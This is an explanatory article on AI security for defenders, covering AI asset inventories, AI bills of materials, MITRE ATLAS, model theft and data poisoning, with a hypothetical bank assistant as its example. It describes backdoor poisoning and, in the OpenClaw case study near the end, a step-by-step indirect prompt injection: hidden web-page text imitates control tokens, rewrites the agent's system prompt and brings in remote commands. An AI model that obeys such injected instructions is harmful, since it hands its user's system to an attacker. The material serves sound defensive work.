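# AI asset inventories, AI threat intelligence, and the theft and poisoning of deployed models

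## What there is to protect in an AI system

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on AI systems, meaning chatbots, fraud detectors, image classifiers and other programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Published advice repeatedly recommends that organisations keep an AI inventory, which is a maintained record of their AI systems and what those systems depend on, and follow threat intelligence, which is evidence about how attackers target such systems. Model theft and data poisoning are often ranked near the top of the list of attacks that organisations should plan for. Model theft is obtaining a model or a working copy of it without permission, and data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns.

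An AI asset is anything an AI system depends on that could be stolen, altered or lost, including weights, data, prompts, code, credentials and computing infrastructure. Some assets are valuable in themselves, while others, such as the key to an encrypted customer file, matter because they protect something else or help an attacker reach it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) draws this distinction in a method, developed at Intel, for analysing attacks by starting from the assets.

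### A bank's assistant, from training data to users

A hypothetical bank runs an assistant on its website, where customers ask about fees, cards and loans. Nothing in its system is unusual.

The bank downloads a language model rather than training one from scratch. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from the American research organisation MITRE, expect most organisations to acquire their language models because training new ones costs so much, though they give no figures. The bank's model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The bank now has one new asset, a large file, and depends on another it has never seen, the text the developer trained the model on.

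The bank can use a hash to check that it has the right file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to publish a hash for each model component they release. If the bank computes the same hash from its copy, nobody has altered the file on the way. The check cannot reveal a fault that was already in the model when the developer computed the hash.

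Next the bank fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of the bank's own data, several years of customer chats that staff have corrected. The assets to protect now include the chats, which are full of personal details, as well as the training code, the training settings and the rented machines used for the training. Fine-tuning also produces a second file of weights that exists nowhere else. Under the ETSI standard, anyone who adapts a model counts as a developer, so the bank now has a developer's duties as well as an operator's.

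Before launch, the bank tests the assistant on a few thousand questions and keeps the results. It then loads the fine-tuned weights onto servers behind an API, an interface that lets the website send questions to the model without holding its weights. Deployment adds three more assets. The first is a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed before every question. The second is a store of policy documents, from which the software adds passages to the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The third is a credential that lets the assistant look up a balance in the account system.

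Once the assistant is in use, the bank logs users' questions and the assistant's answers. Every few months, it adds corrected conversations from that log to its fine-tuning data, so what a customer types may influence a later version of the model.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the assets of any AI system into eight types, and the bank's assistant has all of them.

| Asset type | In the bank's assistant | Use to an attacker |
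|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Questions, system prompt, retrieved passages | Most attacks on a running model begin with a crafted input |
| Outputs | Answers, requests to look up a balance | Material for copying the model; error messages can leak information |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, reasoning steps | Some attacks do not work without them |
| Dataset | The developer's training text, the bank's chats, the document store | Altering it alters whatever learns or draws from it |
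| Model parameters | The base weights and the fine-tuned weights | Possession of the model |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Test questions and pass marks | Loosening them lets bad data or a bad model through |
| Validation or monitoring results | The list of questions the assistant gets wrong | A guide to its weak spots |
| Hyperparameters | The model's architecture, training settings, rules for filtering chats | Help in rebuilding the model |

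People outside AI security would probably think to protect the asset in the fifth row, and perhaps the one in the fourth. The seventh is easier to overlook because a test report looks like paperwork.

The list has no row for servers, ordinary software or access keys, although the same authors count credentials among the assets when they analyse a coding agent. The US National Security Agency's guidance of March 2026 takes a buyer's view. It divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, hardware, infrastructure and third-party services, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*. The bank needs both views, because the eight types are better for working out what an attack would affect and the six components are better for working out whom to call when something goes wrong.

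### How these assets differ from ordinary software

Weights are expensive to produce and almost free to copy. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is a 16-gigabyte file that fits on a cheap memory stick. If a company has trained its own model and keeps the weights secret, one stolen copy gives away the result of that training. But anyone can legally download the bank's base model, so a thief would gain only the changes made by fine-tuning and whatever the weights retain of the customers' chats.

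That second item can be the more serious of the two. Training encodes some of the training data in the weights, so an attacker can sometimes infer that data from the model's behaviour without reaching the database. Kressel and colleagues therefore set a strict rule that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must assume the model now contains that information and protect it accordingly. Under that rule, the bank must protect the weights as customer data, including when a developer copies them to a laptop for a quick test.

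The other large difference is where behaviour comes from. A programmer writes the rules of ordinary software, and a reviewer can read them. A model's rules come from its training data, which nobody has read in full. Kressel and colleagues describe the training sets of commercial language models as huge, ill-defined and poorly characterised by vendors. Joint government guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) nevertheless asks organisations to ensure that their AI data is free of malicious content and has not been tampered with at any stage. The bank can try to do this for its own chats, but for the base model it can only decide how far to trust the developer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest grounds for that trust, including records of the model's origin, the producer's reputation, and wide use and study by others, though these fall well short of an inspection.

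A compromised model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can delete a malicious line of code, but a model has no such line and may have to be retrained. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says in its guidance for security teams that a team can verify that a machine is clean after removing malware, but has to keep checking a model's behaviour over time after an attack.

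An outsider has to break in to read a bank's database, but can probe the assistant just by asking it a question. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore replace the usual distinction between reading and writing with finer grades of access. An ordinary customer can write any input and read every answer to it, and can use those answers to "indirectly inspect" the weights, which means inferring something about them without seeing them. Someone who can "contribute" to an asset can add data to it without being able to read the rest, as a customer does when their chat is used in the next round of fine-tuning. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider this kind of access unusually common in AI and unusually damaging.

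### Theft, poisoning, inventory and intelligence defined

Model theft is an umbrella term for three things that work quite differently.

Weight theft means copying a model's weights from the systems that store or run it, which gives the thief the model itself. The thief needs access to those systems, through a stolen password, a flaw in a server or a dishonest employee.

Parameter recovery means computing some of a model's weights from its answers to chosen queries. The attacker reaches the bank's servers only through the API. This attack would be a poor use of time against the bank, since the base weights are public and fine-tuning has only adjusted them. It would be more useful against a company whose weights are secret, because recovering even some of them has value.

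Unauthorised distillation means collecting many of a model's answers to questions and training a second model to respond in the same way, in breach of the provider's terms. The second model behaves like the original to some degree but has its own weights. People disagree about whether this is theft, since the copyist takes only answers that the provider agreed to supply. Researchers also use these terms loosely. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, for example, treat theft and "extraction" as the same thing, an attempt to approximate the model's parameters.

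Data poisoning means inserting or altering data that a model learns from so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to damage the model's general performance or to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a faint pattern in an image. To plant and use a backdoor this way, the attacker must get data containing the trigger into the training set and later submit an input that contains it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues stress that neither step is enough alone. In their example, an attacker who has poisoned the training data of an image classifier that screens advertisements still fails if he cannot afford to buy the advertising space.

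An AI inventory records each system and asset, with its owner, location, version and use. ETSI also requires it to cover the connections between assets, so the entry for the bank's assistant links to the entries for its base model, its chats and its document store.

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their methods and their traces, prepared so that a defender can act on it. It can be as narrow as the hash of a malicious file or the network address an attack came from, or it can describe a whole method, as the entries in MITRE ATLAS do. ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI, based on real incidents and demonstrations by researchers.

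### Why security teams need both

CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) is a fair sample of the advice that security teams receive. Its contributors and editors work at companies including Google, Amazon, Cisco, IBM, Trend Micro and Anthropic, several of which sell security products, and its urgent tone should be read with that in mind. The advice itself is mostly sober. It has six steps, and in the bank's case they come to roughly this:

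1. Extend risk assessment to the model's ancestry, including whether anyone fine-tuned it on public internet data that could contain malicious examples.
2. Log prompts and usage as well as network traffic, watch for bulk querying that could serve to copy the model, and write response plans for a model that starts leaking data.
3. Apply supply-chain controls to models and agent software, as the bank already does to other software.
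4. Decide who answers for a bad decision by the assistant.
5. Give the assistant its own identity, with only the access it needs.
6. Use AI in defence too, starting with low-risk tasks whose results a person checks.

CoSAI adds that banks in particular need to check outputs, classify their data and keep an audit trail of decisions, in addition to securing the API.

The paper closes with four areas for investment. It lists the asset inventory first, on the principle that nobody can protect what they cannot see. Another is threat modelling, the systematic study of how an attacker could harm a system. CoSAI warns that organisations that misunderstand the threats will overprotect the wrong things and leave serious weaknesses open. ETSI makes both the inventory and the threat analysis mandatory. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and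 colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US standards institute NIST, also groups asset management with risk assessment, under "Identify".

The bank sets priorities by matching its AI inventory against threat intelligence. With only the inventory, it knows what it has exposed but not which items to address first. If it has only the intelligence, it may read that someone has tampered with a certain open-weight model, but it cannot tell whether any of its departments runs that model or one derived from it.

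Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn the matching into a procedure. The defender first lists every asset and the access an attacker could gain to it. If another company made the asset, the defender records an assumption and the reason for it. The defender also keeps a library of attacks, each broken down into the minimum access it requires. Software then compares the list with the library. An attack is in scope if the attacker could meet all its requirements. Otherwise, the defender records why it is out of scope. The library contains nothing specific to one product, so a team can reuse it for the next system. When a new attack appears, the team adds one entry without reanalysing its own systems.

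A backdoor attack on the bank's assistant requires a way to contribute training data and a way to submit inputs. According to the bank's inventory, the fine-tuning data comes partly from customer chats and the assistant accepts free text from customers, so any customer could in principle do both, and the attack is in scope. If the inventory instead listed dialogues written by the bank's own staff as the only source of fine-tuning data, an outside customer could no longer contribute training data. A dishonest employee still could, and the bank still would not know whether the base model's developer had let in poisoned data.

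A match of this kind shows that an attack is possible. Finding out whether anyone is attempting it, and how often it succeeds, requires intelligence about actual attackers, and the harm from a successful attack depends on what the asset is worth to its owner. For example, the bank's API is open to the public, so an attacker may well have the access that parameter recovery needs, but the bank has little reason to spend money on protecting weights that are mostly public already.

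The same matching also works in reverse, from a report to a system. Poisoning is usually discovered after training, if at all, so ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection, so that a developer who hears of a poisoned page can check whether it is in the data. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) does something similar for models on a larger scale. It takes security reports on published models from a public database and traces each model to its parents, to the models derived from it and to the software that refers to it. The bank could do this for its own assistant in minutes if someone had recorded the name and version of the base model. Some researchers want to automate the whole process. The system in *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026)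 represents an organisation's assets as a network, maps known attack paths onto it, and lists everything downstream that a compromised asset could affect.

All of this fails without warning if the inventory is incomplete, because a system that nobody recorded never produces a match. CoSAI asserts that most organisations have limited visibility into their AI systems, and that departments and dependencies contain models nobody knows about. It gives no figures, but there is at least a technical reason to believe it. Security software keeps a list of the programs installed on each company computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) explains that this list includes installed AI products but misses an agent that runs without an installer, and that it cannot show whether anybody uses the tools it lists.

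## What an AI inventory records

An inventory can list a system in too little detail to be useful. If the bank's entry reads only "customer assistant, retail banking", nobody can tell from it whether a warning about a particular open-weight model applies to the bank.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have agreed on what a useful entry should contain. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which also includes the European Commission, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a piece of software. The G7 version, usually called an AI bill of materials, also lists models and data. It describes a single system, so the bank would write one for its assistant and another for its fraud detector.

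The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept in June 2025 and gave example groups of elements. Experts from the agencies worked out the details between August 2025 and February 2026, adding some groups and dropping others. They ended with 50 elements in seven groups, which they call clusters.

An AI system is also software, so its owner needs an ordinary SBOM too. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency issued in July 2026 with partners in a dozen or so other countries, sets the baseline for all software. It lists 17 fields, of which nine describe the SBOM itself and eight describe each component. The component fields include name, version, producer, licence and hash, which is new in this edition. CISA adds nothing specific to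 AI and refers readers to the G7 document. It also allows an SBOM to leave out files that are not code. Model weights are arguably not code, so an ordinary SBOM for the bank's assistant could be complete without listing the model.

### The seven clusters

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents | Question a defender can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date, tool and digital signature of the record itself | Who made this record, and is it current? |
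| System | 9 | Components, producer, version, data flow, data use | What is the system made of, and what can it reach? |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, lineage, hash, training method, licence | Do we run the model in the warning, or a descendant of it? |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, hash, sensitivity, licence | Did our model learn from the data in the warning? |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Does a flaw in a server library affect us? |
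| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certificates, security policy, links to known vulnerabilities | Which defences are in place, and where would a known flaw appear? |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime, response time, request volume | How well does the system resist attack, and is it running normally? |

Four pieces of information do most of the work when a warning arrives.

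A model's lineage is the earlier model that its makers fine-tuned or distilled, and any later models derived from it. A fault in a base model can pass to its descendants, so the bank needs to know the exact version of the parent as well as of its own model. Lineage is only one part of the "Model description" element, which also covers the model's capabilities and known limitations, so a supplier could fill in that element and leave the lineage out. The bank would do better to list the parent as a separate component and record the connection in the dependency element, which can show that one component is largely derived from another. The G7 group also allows a model to have several producers, because one company may train it and others fine-tune it, whereas CISA allows only one producer for each software component.

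The bank must record both the model hash and the algorithm that produced it, since different algorithms give different hashes for the same file. After checking the original download, the bank can periodically recompute the hash on its own servers to see whether anyone has replaced the file. If a warning includes the hash of a tampered model, the bank can search its records for that value.

Such a search finds only exact copies. When an engineer converts the weights to a more compact number format to save memory, the hash changes completely even though the model behaves much as before, and only the lineage connects the two files. A customer who rents a model through an API never holds the file, and the G7 group tells such customers to enter "unknown" in their records. A matching hash shows that the file is unchanged, but the model may still be unsafe.

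Dataset provenance covers where the data came from, how it was collected, who cleaned and labelled it, and how any synthetic data was generated. An outsider could have altered the data at any of these steps. An entry that reads only "web crawl" would omit the sources and collection dates that ETSI requires, and would not help the bank check for a poisoned page.

Data flow describes what passes between the system's components and to outside services, including web searches and exchanges between AI agents. Data usage covers whether the operator logs what users type and uses it to improve the model. In the bank's case, these two elements show how a customer's chat reaches the next round of fine-tuning, which is the route an attacker would need to poison the model. They also show the assistant's link to the account system, and therefore what a hijacked assistant could request.

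Some of the bank's assets have no obvious place in the list, since none of the 50 elements is specifically for a system prompt or a credential. The G7 group considered an element for how much a system may decide on its own. It recognised that this would help judge the damage from a compromise, particularly with agents, but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules. A defender who reads the bank's record can see that the assistant is connected to the account system, but has to ask someone whether it can move money.

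### A sample record for the bank's assistant

A shortened record might look like this. All the values are invented, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash algorithm.

| Cluster | Element | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author and date | The bank's AI platform team, 14 September 2026 |
| Metadata | Generation context | After build, from the files on the live servers |
| System | Name and version | Customer assistant 3.2 |
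| System | Components | Fine-tuned model, document store, retrieval software, chat window |
| System | Data flow | Website → API → model; document store → model; model ↔ account system (balance only) |
| System | Data usage | Questions and answers logged; corrected chats added to the fine-tuning data every quarter |
| Models | Fine-tuned model, lineage | Fine-tuned in August 2026 from base model 2.1 |
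| Models | Fine-tuned model, hash | SHA-256, 7c41…e09b |
| Models | Base model, hash | SHA-256, b2d8…53fa, same as the developer's published value |
| Datasets | Customer chats, provenance | Bank website, 2022 to 2026; answers corrected by bank staff |
| Datasets | Customer chats, sensitivity | Personal and financial data |
| Datasets | Base model's training data, provenance | Unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software | Model server 0.9, with a linked list of libraries |
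| Security properties | Vulnerability referencing | Link to the base model developer's security page |
| Performance indicators | Security metrics | Results of the August 2026 test for hostile instructions |

"Unknown" is a valid entry. CISA asks authors to state whether they do not know a piece of information or are withholding it, because the two call for different responses. The bank does not know what is in the base model's training data, but the developer presumably does. If the developer wrote its own record and did not disclose the sources, the honest entry would be "withheld".

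### CycloneDX and SPDX

Software that searches thousands of records needs them in a common format rather than a table like the one above. CISA names two widely used formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. OWASP, a software security non-profit, introduced CycloneDX, and the Linux Foundation maintains SPDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) also listed a third, SWID tags, but CISA dropped it from its 2026 list, saying it is not widely used.

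In either format, the record is a structured file that gives each component a name, a version and one or more identifiers, and states which components depend on which others. The identifiers let other tools automatically look up components in databases of known vulnerabilities. An author can describe a component's own parts in the same file or link to a separate one, so the bank could link to the base model developer's record if the developer had published one.

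The standards bodies built both formats for ordinary software and have since extended them. According to *AIBoMGen* (2026), CycloneDX now has AI-specific components, and SPDX 3.0 has fields for AI metadata and for compliance with laws such as the EU AI Act. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes and uses a free generator from OWASP. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models and datasets. The generator gathers the model's description, licence, configuration and links, writes them into a CycloneDX file, and scores the file's completeness out of 100.

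*AIGen* (2026) presents a comparable tool for SPDX. The tool takes what it can from the systems that manage training and uses a language model to write other parts of the record. This saves labour, but a language model can produce a plausible entry when the correct entry is "unknown", so somebody should check what it writes.

Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX yet has suitable fields for everything a security team might want to record. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes a security-focused record whose fields include the results of jailbreak tests, which are attempts to prompt a model into breaking its rules. A field-by-field comparison found minimal overlap between this record and CycloneDX 1.6, and the project chose SPDX 3.0 as its main export format for the near term.

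### From one system to a whole organisation

An AI bill of materials has no element for the person at the bank who is responsible for the assistant. "Producer" means whoever made a component, and "author" means whoever wrote the record. Someone who discovers that the base model is compromised needs the responsible person's name and telephone number, and a list of the other departments that run the same model. The AI inventory records this information. It has an entry for every system, including those without a bill of materials, and links to the bill where one exists.

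Few companies publish their AI inventories, but the law requires US federal agencies to publish theirs every year. Agencies list AI "use cases", each of which applies AI to a particular business need and may involve several models and datasets. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the inventories, published the latest combined list on 14 April 2026. It contains 3,611 use cases, of which 1,818 are deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

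The list's growth rate is less clear. Global Government Forum reports a rise of 105 per cent from 1,757 use cases in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69 per cent, which implies about 2,140 in 2024. Agencies may have added entries after the lower count. Some of the growth also reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman told the trade publication FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that this was mainly because the agency had started to include research projects it had previously left out.

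The list has large gaps by design. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form, because OMB considers it impracticable to require an entry for every instance. This is a reasonable limit on paperwork but a drawback for security, since a fault in one popular commercial product could affect many agencies at once. Some agencies helped by publishing separate lists of their commercial AI products for the first time in the 2025 round.

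Brookings found that most of the 2025 entries also lack details of how the use case was developed. Of the roughly 1,600 that include them, contractors helped develop about 63 per cent. More than 85 per cent of deployed "high-impact" uses, those that serve as the principal basis for important decisions, lack some of the risk information that OMB requires.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and produced its first, with seven entries, in March 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*.

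The most detailed audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examined the internal inventory of the IRS, the US tax agency, as of June 2025. The inventory listed 126 active use cases, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. Over a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the system was running. One entry combined two tools for programmers, one that translated code and another that answered questions about it. IRS officials disagreed that these needed two entries, since staff used both for the same purpose. A security team would want separate entries, because a flaw in one tool may not exist in the other.

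The inventory also omitted whole systems, such as the AI that an outside company, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including its biometric checks, and several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. Other systems were added late. The IRS started work in November 2022 on a system to identify users of its computers who might be insider threats, but the system did not appear in the inventory until June 2025. Before then, nobody could have matched a warning to it by searching the inventory.

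### How organisations find their AI

The IRS had trouble partly because it relied on people to report AI. An organisation can also search for AI with software.

A code scan searches an organisation's own programs for AI libraries, model names and the web addresses of AI providers. At the bank it would find the assistant, because the bank's engineers wrote the code that loads the model. It cannot find AI inside a product whose code the bank does not have. A cloud scan searches the organisation's rented computing accounts for model servers, machines with AI chips, and large files in the formats developers use for weights. It covers only the accounts the organisation knows about.

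Network logs can catch some of what the scans miss. If an employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot from an office computer, the network records a connection to the provider's address. The logs usually show when the employee connected and how much data went out, but not what the employee was doing. The logs may also miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to a product already in use, since the traffic can go to the same address as before.

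Procurement records may not show which of an organisation's purchases use AI. In May 2025, IRS procurement officials told GAO that they had not set out to review all of the agency's existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. They said that searching for "AI" has limits because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. The officials responsible for the ID.me contract had not known that the company used AI. Even so, an official who tried keyword searches considered them feasible, and GAO noted that the IRS already owned contract software, listed in its AI inventory, that had an AI search function.

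The last method is to ask the staff. This works only if they know the rule, agree on what counts as AI and are willing to answer. IRS policy required entries for all AI, but officials with contracted systems told GAO they had not realised it applied to them. The criminal investigators found the federal rules on commercial tools unclear and worried about exposing sensitive work. The definition of AI also changed, so agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

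Most of these methods miss tools that nobody has approved. An employee who uses a free chatbot on a private phone leaves no contract, no company account and no trace on the office network, and has a reason not to mention it. Agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, are even harder to find. An agent may be a short script that an employee runs under their own login. Lists of installed programs miss such a script, the systems it changes record its actions under the employee's name, and a weekly scan can miss it if it runs for only ten minutes. The best an organisation can do is compare the results of different methods. If the network log shows regular traffic to an AI provider from a department with no entry in the inventory, someone should ask the department about it.

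### How complete the published records are

Even if the bank has found every system it runs, it still depends on suppliers for much of the information in the record. Several recent studies have measured how much suppliers publish.

Erfan and colleagues conducted the largest study. They began with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, and ran the OWASP generator on each. The format's required fields were complete in every record, but meaningful descriptions and information on limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were sparse or missing. Complete required fields mean little, since they mostly identify the model and a program can fill them in from its name. Because the researchers generated the records from public pages, the results show what the bank could assemble for itself. A supplier writing its own record could include more.

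Most of the other evidence concerns model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models and that such generators draw on. The manual check in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found that nearly 68 per cent of models had no information about training data and about 85 per cent lacked details of the training process. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found better coverage of technical details. Over 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, evaluation and computing needs, but coverage of several other categories important for transparency was below half. The two studies used different samples and scoring, so their figures do not directly contradict each other.

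Documentation is worse for datasets. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) reports an analysis by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards on Hugging Face, of which only 3.47 per cent, or about 400, described their source data. When a poisoned source is discovered, dataset provenance is the inventory entry a defender most needs. Because developers seldom publish it, the entry will often be "unknown", as in the bank's sample record.

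The G7 working group does not require anyone to fill the gap. It describes its elements as voluntary and leaves room for national law to go further. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide an SBOM, and the AI Act has its own documentation duties. Where no such law applies, the bank's best way to get the gap filled is probably through its contract with the supplier, but it has no contract with the developer of a free open-weight model.

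Records also go out of date. CISA wants a new SBOM for every new version of the software, and the bank fine-tunes its assistant every few months and may change its document store every week. CISA acknowledges that software delivered over the internet can change so often that new records overwhelm both sender and recipient. *AIBoMGen* says manual upkeep is a significant barrier to adoption, and proposes that training software write the record itself, with hashes and a signature, while it trains the model. This would keep the record up to date with the model. The signature would prove who signed the record and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the contents are accurate and complete. CISA leaves accuracy and completeness outside its minimum elements.

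### What a partial record is good for

The IRS team that runs the inventory answered much of this criticism by saying it preferred a partial entry to none. After staff cuts in 2025, it suspended its quality reviews and accepted incomplete entries. Officials told GAO that a name, a contact and a business unit were enough to make the team aware of a system. GAO still recommended proper checks, and the IRS agreed.

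An AI inventory plausibly helps an organisation respond to an attack faster, because the alternative is to ask every department in turn. CISA states that an organisation with SBOMs can check whether it has a newly reported vulnerable component much faster than one without. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, likewise expects shorter response times from the AI version in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither agency offers measurements. Speed also depends on connecting the records to other tools, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an AI bill of materials is not sufficient unless it is linked to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

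The bank can trust a match in a partial record, but the absence of a match doesn't rule out a problem unless the record's gaps are marked. CISA wants recipients who don't find a component in an SBOM to be able to conclude that a flaw in that component doesn't affect them, but they can only do so if the list is complete.

The "Unknown" in the sample record is therefore worth recording. If a warning concerns base model 2.1, the bank finds the match in minutes and calls the owner. If it concerns a poisoned public dataset, a search for the dataset's name finds nothing, but the "Unknown" beside the base model's training data keeps the bank from concluding that the model is safe. Staff then have to ask the developer, and they know which version to ask about.

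## What AI threat intelligence contains

A description of how an attacker tampered with one model can also help defenders of other models, because attackers reuse their methods on new targets. MITRE ATLAS is the best-known public collection of such descriptions.

### How MITRE ATLAS is organised

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It started ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from CyberDefenders, which trains security analysts.

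The catalogue has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it. A technique is a way of achieving it, and many techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. A mitigation is a defence against one or more techniques. A case study breaks an attack down into steps and assigns a tactic and a technique to each. Every entry has a number, so organisations with different vocabularies can refer to the same method. A September 2026 advisory on model copying, for instance, maps the methods it describes to ATLAS.

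Fourteen of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and the other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" means gaining some level of access to the model, from sending it questions through an API to full knowledge of its internals. "AI Attack Staging" means preparing an attack on a particular model, for example by training a substitute model to practise on. MITRE (2026) notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

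Most attacks on AI also involve ordinary intrusion. In one ATLAS case study, Microsoft's own testers attacked an internal Azure service. According to PromptRiskDB, an unofficial site that reproduces ATLAS records, the testers first gathered information about the target model and logged in with a valid account. They then found the model file and its training data and copied both out by conventional means. They took a step specific to AI only after that, when they used the stolen model to work out inputs that would fool it. A company that closely watched its accounts and file transfers would have had several chances to catch them earlier.

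ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives its size in September 2025. CyberDefenders describes the May 2026 release, and EC-Council, a certification body for security professionals, gives the number of mitigations in August 2026.

| | September 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | About 101 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques together | 112 | About 170 |
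| Mitigations | 26 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

Much of the new material came from a project between MITRE and companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, many of them about language models and agents. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so any count soon goes out of date. The growth reflects how much effort people put into documenting attacks and is weak evidence of how often attacks happen.

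### One case study, step by step

In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer without constant supervision. It contains four case studies. In one of them, number AML.CS0051, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take over the agent:

1. The attacker puts hidden instructions in a web page, and the agent reads the page during an ordinary task. This is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model inside material it is processing and not from its user.
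2. The hidden text imitates OpenClaw's control tokens, the special markers that help the model tell different kinds of text apart. The model takes the text for a legitimate instruction and calls a tool that can run commands without restriction.
3. The resulting script adds the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts. Closing the page no longer helps, because the agent will receive those instructions again.
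4. The attacker sends further commands from a remote server, and the agent carries them out.

A defender can use this sequence to decide where to intervene. MITRE recommends countering the injection with filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and a rule that stops the agent from calling tools on the basis of untrusted data. To counter tampering with the agent's memory, it recommends logging, tighter permissions, and separating the part that reads untrusted material from the part that can act. MITRE lists the defences against changes to the agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation", which is a good reason to concentrate on the earlier steps.

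Defenders can also use the sequence to decide what to look for in logs, such as an agent that runs a command immediately after reading a web page, or a system prompt that changed although no employee edited it.

The bank's assistant is less exposed than OpenClaw because it reads policy documents rather than the open web, and the worst a hijacker could do with its credential is look up balances. But anyone who can add a file to the document store could attempt the first step. The bank should also search its inventory for other agents that both read outside material and run commands, since those match the whole sequence.

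### Attacks in the wild and demonstrations

HiddenLayer's attack was a demonstration. The other three OpenClaw case studies also come from security researchers, although MITRE introduces the set as "critical incidents". In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet and used them to read stored credentials. The exposure was real, but the case study does not report that a criminal exploited it.

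ShadowRay is a case of actual criminal attacks on Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. One of Ray's interfaces, the Jobs API, lets users send programs for those machines to run. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay* explains that the interface allows this by design but has no authentication, and that Ray's default settings may expose it to the internet. Anyone who could reach it could run programs on those machines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), MITRE's research partnership with industry, reports that unknown attackers did so over seven months and stole sensitive information.

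ATLAS marks the difference in two places. It classes each case study as an incident or an exercise, and ShadowRay is an incident. Since 2025 it has also given each technique one of three maturity labels, which MITRE defines by the evidence behind them:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have made the technique work in an academic or research setting |
| Demonstrated | Testers have made it work against a realistic AI system |
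| Realized | An attacker has used it in a real incident |

"Realized" means that the technique has worked for an attacker at least once. The technique may still be rare, and some of its variants may never have been used in a real attack. In the 2026 data file, for example, MITRE labels the technique of acquiring public AI files "Realized" but its sub-technique for datasets only "Demonstrated".

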